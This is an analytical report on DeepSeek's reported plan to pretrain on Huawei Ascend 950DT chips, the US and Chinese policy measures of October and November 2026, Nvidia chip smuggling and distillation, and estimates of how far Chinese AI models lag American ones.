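The B200 calculates about four and a half times as fast as the 950DT, close to the four-to-one ratio in Liang's estimate. The 950DT does better on memory and links. That suits it to inference, where a chip often spends more time reading memory than calculating. Huawei makes up for the slower chips by connecting more of them. It has confirmed a system that joins 1,024 chips and plans one with 8,192.

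Slow chips alone would not stop DeepSeek from pretraining a large model. When Huawei trained a 718-billion-parameter model called Pangu on about 10,000 older Ascend chips, it got about 41% of their theoretical speed, according to Huxiu. If 10,000 950DTs did as well, repeating V4-Pro's pretraining would take:

**9.7 × 10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.41) ≈ 2.4 million seconds, or about 27 days**

That is probably optimistic, because faster chips tend to spend more of their time waiting for data. It also assumes that nothing breaks.

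### Why the cluster is the hard part

At each training step, every chip does part of the work, and the chips combine their results before starting the next step. One slow chip can hold up the others, and one failure can halt the run. Engineers then have to isolate the faulty chip, reload the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since it was saved.

Even reliable chips fail often when there are thousands of them. Suppose each of 10,000 chips fails on average once in 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. The average time between failures in the cluster is:

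**50,000 hours ÷ 10,000 = 5 hours**

A 27-day run would have about 130 failures. If each failure added an hour of repairs and repeated work, the run would take about 20% longer. If each added five hours, the run would take twice as long.

Huawei gives a better figure than the one in this example, an average of 300 hours between failures for a group of 1,000 chips. Huxiu converts that to about one failure every 19 hours in a cluster of 16,000. Nvidia's large clusters break down too, but its customers have spent years building tools to recover quickly, and Huawei's customers are behind. DeepSeek has useful experience with recovery, since it already saves each token as a model generates it during reinforcement learning, so that it can resume after a crash.

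Communication is also harder in a big cluster. In a mixture of experts, each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to come back. When DeepSeek spread the experts over eight Ascend chips, it measured a return speed of 347 GB per second. With 128 chips, the speed fell 20% to 278 GB per second.

By DeepSeek's own rule, that may still be fast enough. In the V4 report, it calculates that a link speed of 1 GB per second is enough to keep up with about 6.14 trillion calculations per second in V4-Pro. A 950DT would need:

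**1,000 trillion ÷ 6.14 trillion ≈ 163 GB per second**

But the rule covers only the traffic between experts. In training, chips must also combine their proposed changes to the parameters, often over slower links between groups of chips. DeepSeek made its measurements with a test version of Huawei's firmware, and Huxiu warns that the commercial version may be slower.

Some developers have reportedly overcome these problems. TMTPost says Zhipu trained GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters, entirely on Ascend 910C chips. If so, 财联社 goes too far in saying nobody has yet shown whether a top Chinese model can be pretrained on Chinese chips. But GLM-5 has less than half as many parameters as V4-Pro, and DeepSeek's next leading model may well be even larger. DeepSeek also has to finish training quickly enough to keep up with developers that use Nvidia's chips.

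### V5 and when the results could be known

On 3 November, 财联社 reported that the model DeepSeek planned to pretrain on Ascend was V5, citing several people in the supply chain. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relayed a similar story from the STAR Market Daily. The two Chinese reports appeared on the same day and cite unnamed industry sources, so they may not be independent. According to Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026), DeepSeek and Huawei could extend their work to full training in 2027.

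Supply could delay the plan. Huawei makes a few hundred thousand 950DTs a year, and DeepSeek's order could take up about 40% of that. In October, Huawei was still testing the large systems built from these chips, and volume deliveries were due around the end of the year. Estimates for filling the whole order range from a year to at least 18 months.

The Inner Mongolia site will not be ready for a run that starts in 2026 either. It could begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. DeepSeek would have to start the run elsewhere, possibly on Huawei's cloud service. TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026) reports that Huawei planned to install the 950DT there in August. Huxiu expects no meaningful results before 2027 and thinks judging the full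 system will take until 2028.

DeepSeek's code mentions V5 but reveals little about the model's schedule. In late October, people noticed the names "deepseek-v5", "deepseek-v5-open" and "deepseek-v5-next" in a test file for DeepSeek Harness, the company's agent software. The tests check which models the program shows to users and when it asks them to install an update. TechNode's *DeepSeek V5 identifiers surface in official Harness code repository* (2026) found no specifications, scores or release date in the file.

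The names may only be placeholders. One of them requires version 99 of the software, which had not yet reached version 1. TMTPost's *DSH测试文件“泄密”，DeepSeek V5就要来了？* argues that engineers would prepare only for a model that was at least planned, which is reasonable but doesn't show that training had begun. An engineer added the names on 24 September, about three months before the earliest reported start of pretraining on Ascend.

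## What Washington and Beijing did in October and November 2026

Within five weeks of DeepSeek's October release, the US government had published a ban on the company's products in federal civilian agencies and a rule to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries. Beijing had proposed its own controls on exporting AI technology. The American measures all originated before the release, though the timing makes them and Beijing's proposal look like responses to the new model.

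| Measure | Earlier step | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on DeepSeek in US civilian agencies | The Department of Homeland Security signed the order on 24 July | Published on 20 October |
| US rule on remote access to AI chips | The House of Representatives passed a bill with a similar aim in January | In force since 19 November |
| Three chip bills in Congress | Lawmakers moved to add them to the annual defence bill in July | Not yet law |
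| China's controls on exporting AI technology | None reported | Draft, but companies must already register some deals |

### The Entity List decision in June

In June the administration considered a much heavier measure against DeepSeek. Morales (2026), in *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List*, relayed a report that the company was due to be added for supporting China's military and intelligence operations. The White House held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, and also spared the memory maker CXMT and other Chinese companies.

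This listing, like those Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July, could have cut Americans off from DeepSeek's models as well as restricting the company's American supplies. The White House therefore had a strong measure available months before October but, for diplomatic reasons, chose not to use it.

### The ban in federal civilian agencies

In October, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued Order 2026-01, which, according to Huxiu, requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they have. The order also covers other companies' products and services based on DeepSeek's models. National security systems come under a separate authority. Agencies have 60 days to ask in writing for an exception. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that the order does not affect private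 computers or personal use.

DHS gave data protection and the risk of malware as its reasons, according to *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026). The data concern applies mainly to DeepSeek's own service, but according to Huxiu, the order makes no exception for copies of the model on American servers.

That part of the ban will also be the hardest to enforce. A software company can build on a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's model without telling its customers. Agencies will have to ask their suppliers which models they use, and some suppliers may not know what their own suppliers use.

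Reuters reported the ban on Monday 19 October, in a story BNN Bloomberg carried as *U.S. banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026). The same day, Chen (2026) wrote in *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies* that the decision came a couple of days after DeepSeek's latest release. But DHS had signed the order on 24 July, 85 days before that release, so it cannot have been a response to V4.1-Flash-1017. It is unclear why the order took nearly three months to become public.

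The order is dated July, during the dispute over Kimi K3 and two days after the White House accused Moonshot of training K3 on an American model's outputs. Huxiu reports that the order names Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen as concerns but does not ban them. American politicians had been trying to restrict DeepSeek for much longer. On 7 February 2025, less than three weeks after R1 came out, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). New York, Tennessee and Virginia had taken similar steps before the DHS order became public.

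The ban costs DeepSeek almost nothing directly, because Huxiu says it had no US government customers. American software companies have more to lose, since they can no longer build DeepSeek's cheap models into products they sell to the government. Huxiu expects other American businesses, especially those with government contracts, to avoid DeepSeek too. China's foreign ministry objected that Washington was using national security to politicise trade and technology, according to The Dispute Index's *DHS DeepSeek federal ban and China's response* (2026).

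### The November rule on remote access to chips

US export controls had stopped companies from shipping the best AI chips to China, but not from renting them to Chinese companies in other countries. The gap dates from January 2009, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that export rules did not cover computing capacity provided through the cloud. BIS confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore train a model in Malaysia on Nvidia chips that nobody could legally send to China.

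BIS put a new rule on public display on 16 November, and it took effect on the 19th. The rule closes much of the gap by controlling the supply of chips to data centres, but leaves cloud rental itself largely outside the definition of an export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the fullest account. Anyone who exports or re-exports advanced AI chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to certain companies. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. In export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly likely.

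The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance". To find a chip's total, engineers multiply its speed in trillions of calculations per second by the number of bits in each number. Nvidia's B200 performs about 4,500 trillion calculations per second with 8-bit numbers, so it counts for 36,000 units. A data centre reaches the limit with:

**12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips**

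That is a small cluster for AI training. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 would have been nearly three times the limit. If 333 B200s ran at 41% of their theoretical speed, as Huawei's chips did when training Pangu, they would take about six months to repeat V4-Pro's pretraining.

Operators can't avoid the limit just by spreading chips over several sites, because the rule counts linked data centres together if they share work as a single system. The rule also applies if an operator buys chips for other customers and later starts serving Chinese ones. American chips count even if they are inside a foreign-made server.

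Data centres that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they may "face future export restrictions". Everyone else had to comply from 19 November, except some companies whose shipments were already on their way.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion to unauthorised destinations higher than normal in all five countries. Companies with American headquarters can qualify for an exemption, though exporters must report those shipments. An American cloud company could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence under this part of the rule, while a Malaysian competitor would need one.

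Other provisions affect chip design and manufacture. Chip factories generally have to assume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, and BIS has narrowed the ways they can do so when the chip's designer lacks American approval. BIS also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that it had stopped enforcing in May 2025. The repeal also ended an American control on exporting the parameters of certain AI models.

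### Why the rule came in November

The rule followed a scandal over Nvidia's chips. Investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese businesses, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

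Representative Michael Lawler had already introduced a bill in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access, and the House passed it in January 2026. Shortly before the rule appeared, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer criticism. The Megaspeed affair probably explains the rule's timing better than DeepSeek's update. BIS had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list in June 2025.

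The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule that BIS issued, according to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

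This unusual arrangement followed a public disagreement inside the administration. Bessent had said the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, it was the same concern that kept DeepSeek off the Entity List in June. Trump left for Asia the day the rule became public, expecting to meet President Xi Jinping for the third time that year.

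China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 17 November. It said the rule interfered with normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies, according to Tao (2026), *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*. Moonshot may have more to lose than DeepSeek because it does about 70% of its pretraining for leading models on Nvidia chips rented abroad, according to research cited by Huxiu.

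### Congress and the Nvidia hearings

*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in mid-July that lawmakers were moving to go further by adding three export-control measures to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress has passed this defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure is more likely to become law if it is added to the bill.

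The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department track chips to stop smuggling. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on supplying Chinese chipmakers. That could affect DeepSeek indirectly, since the company plans to depend more on Huawei's chips.

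By 15 October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's version, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). The chip measures then needed the support of Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee. He first endorsed them on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

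Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, for at least 18 months. The administration already bans sales of the most advanced chips, but a law would make that policy much harder to change. Washington still considered sales of the older H200 case by case, although Tao reports that shipments of that generation had halted by late November.

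None of the three bills had become law by early December. Leaders expected to publish the combined defence bill within days, and its wording could still change before the final votes. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said on 29 November that the administration would also tighten its own controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

Huang appeared before a closed session in the House on 1 December and the Senate Banking Committee two days later. He testified as Nvidia's chief executive, although his resignation had been reported in November. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that members of both parties questioned him about smuggling and Megaspeed. Scott said that "our national security was jeopardized", and Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, also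 asked why the government had let it happen.

Jensen Huang said in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that he did not believe Megaspeed had been diverting chips and that Nvidia would cooperate with inquiries. He told the House that he had not shared confidential information with the former Megaspeed executive Alice Huang, according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* (2026). He also told senators that Nvidia had created the post of chief compliance officer and developed software to detect smuggled chips.

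Huang defended open models as important to America's "freedom to innovate". Defending them also serves Nvidia's commercial interest, as did his opposition in July to a ban on Chinese models. The hearing did little to relieve the pressure on the company. "The knives are going to get sharpened," a Wall Street analyst said in CBS News' *Nvidia faces even more heat after Jensen Huang's rocky Senate hearing* (2026).

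### China's proposed export controls

Beijing proposed controlling exports of model parameters while Washington was dropping its own unenforced control on them. In October the Chinese government published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. Huxiu reports that the draft covers the core technology of large models, including their parameters and important versions saved during training. The government invited comments until 15 November.

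One part applied from the day of the announcement and required companies to register certain deals, including transfers of ownership and licences for use abroad.

Huxiu puts the threshold for large models at 2 trillion parameters. Among the open-weight models that featured most in the year's market debates, only Kimi K3 is that big:

| Model | Total parameters | Over 2 trillion? |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Yes |
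| DeepSeek's V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | No |
| Zhipu's GLM-5 | 0.744 trillion | No |
| DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash | 0.552 trillion | No |

V4.1-Flash-1017 is just over a quarter of the threshold size, so it is unlikely to have prompted the proposal. But DeepSeek's next big model would reach the threshold if it were 25% larger than V4-Pro, and Huxiu reports that more Chinese developers are working on models of 3 trillion parameters or more.

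Size is a crude measure of what a model can do. DeepSeek replaced V4-Pro with V4.1-Flash, which has about a third as many parameters. If developers keep getting better results from smaller models, some of China's most useful AI could stay below the threshold. A developer might also design a model to stay just under it.

Huxiu expects the controls to particularly hurt deals in which a Chinese developer licenses a model to a foreign cloud company for a share of the revenue. Moonshot's plan to sell K3 through Amazon's cloud is the main example. Huxiu thinks DeepSeek's approach is less exposed. DeepSeek sells access through its own service and publishes its parameters under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use them freely.

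The draft may still affect free downloads, because it covers parameters and a free licence lets people abroad use them. If the final rules treat publication as an export, developers might need permission before releasing their largest models. The controls could not undo the release of K3, because Moonshot published its parameters in July.

The proposal worried people who depend on Chinese models. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that losing these models would harm start-ups and research institutions around the world even more than China's own AI industry. Thorbecke saw the proposal as a sign that Beijing could cut off the supply, not that it was doing so. American start-ups had worried over the summer that Washington would block Chinese models, and now they had reason to worry about Beijing as well.

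DeepSeek may also restrict downloads itself. On 3 December it published conditions for withholding its most advanced models from download. The policy can affect only future models, but companies that expect to run each new DeepSeek model on their own chips can no longer assume they will be able to download it.

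## Whether US export controls are working

US export controls have not kept cheap Chinese models off the market, and restricted Nvidia chips have reached China in large numbers. The controls have probably still slowed the development of China's best models. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because Chinese developers have also rented American chips abroad and trained on the outputs of American models.

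### What the controls are for

People who disagree about the controls often have different aims. Some want to keep advanced chips out of China, and others mainly want to slow China's best models. Investors tend to ask whether the controls protect American companies from cheap competition, which was never the official purpose. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) reports that the Biden administration said in October 2022 that it wanted to limit China's ability to make the most advanced chips and other technology that its government could misuse.

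DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 costs about a sixtieth as much as Claude Opus 5 on the example coding task, so US export controls have clearly not prevented cheap competition. But it is well behind Opus 5 on harder tests, which makes it weak evidence about China's best models. It is no evidence about whether restricted chips are reaching China, because DeepSeek has not named the chips it used.

### Arguments that the controls are failing

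The simplest argument that the controls aren't working is that Chinese companies keep releasing good models. In September 2023, more than a year before R1, Patel, Ahmad and Xie thought it "abundantly clear" that the controls were failing. In *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Chinese models scored 6% below American ones in June, compared with 9% in May and 10% to 15% over the previous year. Its analyst Robert Lea said Kimi K3 showed that Zhipu's success "was not a one-off".

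The best defense of the controls is that nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without them. A gap that shrank from 10% to 6% might otherwise have closed completely. This is a fair point, but it could be made whatever the result, so defenders of the controls also need direct evidence that a shortage of chips has held Chinese developers back.

Another argument is that scarcity has made Chinese developers more efficient. Bloomberg Intelligence says American developers use plentiful Nvidia chips to get the best performance they can, while Chinese developers take a leaner approach and may give up some performance. Chamath Palihapitiya argued much the same after R1.

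Efficient methods spread, however, especially when their inventors publish them. Suppose an American developer has ten times as many chips as a Chinese one, and a new method halves the computing each task needs. Once both use the method, both can do twice as much, and the American developer still has a ten-to-one advantage. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) lists two of DeepSeek's software libraries among the Chinese innovations that benefit developers everywhere. So efficiency helps Chinese companies sell cheap models to customers who need only a fairly good one, but it does not necessarily help China catch up with the best American models.

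The controls may also speed up Chinese chipmaking. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued this in an April 2026 interview, quoted in Futurum's *Escape Velocity* (2026). He said that earlier policies had driven American telecommunications companies out of most of the world, and warned against conceding another market. Nvidia would profit from selling to China, but Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst with no stake in the company, also told Tao that a long halt in shipments of Nvidia's H200 could hasten the move to Chinese chips.

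Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 is poor evidence that export controls help Chinese chipmakers. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, but many contained dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, that the Taiwanese company TSMC had made in violation of the controls. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of these dies, enough in principle for every Ascend chip it shipped in both years, even though the more advanced Ascend 910C uses two. Its Chinese supplier SMIC, meanwhile, struggled to increase production because the controls also cover chipmaking equipment. Huawei's Ascend 950 will be a better test of whether the controls help Chinese chipmakers.

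Chinese companies' orders for Nvidia chips also suggest that domestic chips were not good enough. By January 2026, when the American government began allowing some H200 sales to China, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million, according to the think tank IFP. Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. IFP argues that such sales have a downside for America, because Nvidia could have made newer B200s instead. It calculates that the B200 production given up for each exported H200 would have provided 1.7 times the H200's processing power.

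Patel and colleagues favour some controls but defend letting Chinese developers rent chips outside China. They argue that American companies earn money from the chips, the US government can see what the developers are doing and cut them off, and China has slightly less reason to use its own hardware. However, cutting off a developer does not take back a model it has already trained, which weakens their argument.

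### Arguments that the controls are working

Chinese developers say they cannot get enough computing power, and Liang told DeepSeek's investors the same in July. In the podcast episode *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026), The Information's Asia bureau chief discusses why DeepSeek and Moonshot have money for more computing power than they can get. *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Tencent has delayed its next model and that Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, blames American chip controls.

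American companies also faced shortages of memory and chips in 2026, but Chinese companies often can't legally solve the problem with money alone. A company with slow growth may also find foreign rules a convenient excuse to give its shareholders.

DeepSeek's admission in April that it was three to six months behind is consistent with a shortage of chips, but companies can be behind for other reasons. Smuggling is stronger evidence that the controls matter, though it also shows that some chips get past them. People pay middlemen and risk prison for chips only when they can't easily buy them and don't have good substitutes.

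The most specific evidence came in a Reuters report on 26 November, which The Business Times carried as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November, and then hoped to finish it by the end of the year. A source said the new American rule on remote access to chips could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the usual gap between its big releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its foreign computing. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so this would delay K4 from January 2027 to around the middle of that year.

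These delays are weaker evidence of the controls' effect than they look. The rule took effect on 19 November, so it can hardly explain why a model due that month was already late. One of Reuters' sources blamed the delay partly on American developers' new safeguards against distillation. The longer delays are forecasts, and all the sources are anonymous. On 23 November Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and said its new design can match models three or four times its size. If independent tests confirm that, Zhipu may not need GLM-5.5 as urgently.

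The rule seems to have affected the supply of chips quickly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) relays reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused related loans. The rental price of an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 about a month later, according to The Business Times. Lost Chinese demand could explain some of that 7% fall, though rental prices move for many reasons.

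Chinese developers are already looking for other ways to get computing power. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Moonshot is trying to rent more of it in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

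### How many restricted chips reached China

SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* (2026) converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips, or one kilowatt per chip. Newer chips need more than that once cooling is included, so the real number is probably lower. SemiAnalysis's estimate excludes the weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls, such as the H800.

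SemiAnalysis tracks AI chip production and shipments, and finds that manufacturers ship more chips than there are in the data centres it can find outside China. The same reasoning works for a single buyer. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers. Those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

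Most of SemiAnalysis' data is private, but Nanos and colleagues support the estimate with public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of this difference arises because the two record indirect shipments differently. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, while China records an import from Taiwan. That route is legal for ordinary servers, so the ratio does not measure smuggling.

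Servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, and the average rose steeply in 2026. Ordinary servers cost far less, even with expensive memory, so many of these servers must contain AI chips. Nanos and colleagues estimate the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

Some of it could be legal. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 licensed H200s have entered mainland China since December 2025. With eight chips in each $400,000 server, they would be worth:

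**(40,000 ÷ 8) × $400,000 = $2 billion**

Even if every licensed chip came by these routes, about $9 billion would remain unexplained. But the trade figures do not come close to proving the full 1.5 gigawatts. At the Bangkok company's ratio of money to electricity, $11 billion of servers would need:

**($11 billion ÷ $2.5 billion) × 100 megawatts = 440 megawatts**

The rest would have to come from earlier years and from routes the statistics don't show. SemiAnalysis believes the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States. Its total is plausible, but outsiders can check less than a third of it.

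Other estimates also run to hundreds of thousands of chips. Two people who know Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed, told The Information that she helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion. Grunewald says these shipments brought about 240,000 banned chips into China. He estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

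### Nvidia's response

Jensen Huang maintained for years that there was no evidence of Nvidia chips being diverted to China. Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang changed that position under oath at a closed House hearing on 1 December 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China*). Two days later, Huang told senators that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

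Huang said in his written statement that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. He also said that no company could stop smuggling alone. He gave no estimate of how many chips had reached China, so the statement neither supports nor contradicts SemiAnalysis' figure.

The dispute over Megaspeed shows how hard it is to count the chips. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia checked in late 2025, it found about 86,000 and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many were there. Nvidia said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them told reporters or officials that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Deutscher reports that Nvidia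 sold Megaspeed more than $800 million of chips after adding the company to an internal block list.

### Why leaked chips confuse the argument

If hundreds of thousands of restricted chips are in China, and Chinese companies rent many more abroad, nobody can assume that a particular Chinese model was trained without them. Critics' common argument that restricting strong chips achieves little, because Chinese developers have built good models on weak ones, therefore depends on evidence of which chips the developers used.

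Half a million smuggled chips would be 25 times the roughly 20,000 that Liang said DeepSeek was running. A developer of that size could get all its chips from a small share of the smuggled supply, though this does not show that DeepSeek has any smuggled chips.

The evidence about Moonshot is more direct. The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). Grunewald also cites Chinese financing documents that describe Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers inside China, owned by a drone distributor that had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, Kimi K3, the Chinese model that worried investors most in 2026, relied heavily on American hardware.

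Leaks are therefore evidence that the controls do not reliably keep chips out of China, but they also weaken the claim that Chinese developers can do without those chips. Supporters of the controls conclude that better enforcement would slow China more. That is reasonable, but only better enforcement can test it, and smugglers have so far found new intermediaries whenever officials caught the old ones.

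### Distillation as another explanation

Chinese developers may also have saved computing power by training on American models' answers, a practice called distillation. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. The same month, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, according to Constantin.

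Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July. International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026) reports that American officials believe some forms could violate intellectual property protections.

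Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The US government wants support for restrictions, and the two people familiar with the developers have reason to play down distillation.

A rough calculation helps to show what distillation can and cannot do. If each of the 23 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, the total would be:

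**23 million × 5,000 = 115 billion tokens**

DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, nearly 300 times as many. Distillation on this scale can't replace pretraining, which needs most of the chips. It is more useful in later training, when a model learns to reason and use tools from a much smaller number of good examples. Anthropic may have missed some exchanges, and Moonshot could have collected answers from other companies' models.

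Distillation seems to matter a good deal to at least two developers, Zhipu and Moonshot. Reuters' sources said American safeguards had slowed both. Moonshot responded by distilling models from Google and Meta, which suggests that one company's safeguards won't stop the practice.

Chip controls cannot prevent distillation, because collecting another model's answers requires access to that model but very few chips. But a distilled model is also poor evidence that good AI needs little computing, since some of the computing behind it took place in an American data centre at an American developer's expense. Its low price is also poor evidence that good AI is cheap to develop, because the Chinese developer did not pay the full cost of discovering what the model learned.

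In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate the capabilities China builds with its own chips, researchers and data from those it derives from the United States. The American contribution includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments and espionage. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it is probably important and relatively easy to reduce. Moonshot's switch to Google and Meta suggests that American developers would have to cooperate to reduce it.

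### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates put China's lag in 2026 at about three to eight months. The longest series comes from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many test scores into one index and compares when American and Chinese models reached similar levels. It has also used the index to compare open-weight and closed models.

The American government's testing body, CAISI, estimated a longer lag after evaluating a DeepSeek model in May, partly on tests that developers could not see in advance. In an online discussion of the evaluation, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* (2026), one participant raised the obvious objection that outsiders cannot repeat tests that only the American government can run, but still thought it more likely that DeepSeek had tuned its model for public tests. Mozilla's estimate was shorter, according to Tom's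 Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026).

| Source of estimate | Lag | Period | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Since 2023 | Chinese and American models on a combined index |
| Epoch AI | 4 months on average | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models on the same index |
| DeepSeek | 3 to 6 months | April 2026 | V4-Pro and leading closed models on reasoning tests |
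| CAISI | About 8 months | May 2026 | A DeepSeek model and American models, including on unpublished tests |
| Mozilla | 4 months | September 2026 | Chinese open-weight models and leading American ones on benchmarks |
| Industry view relayed by Huxiu | 6 to 12 months | October 2026 | Informal judgement |

These estimates do not show a clear trend because they compare different models on different tests. Even with the same scores, the method can change the estimate a lot. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to measure a lag when developers release models only every few months.

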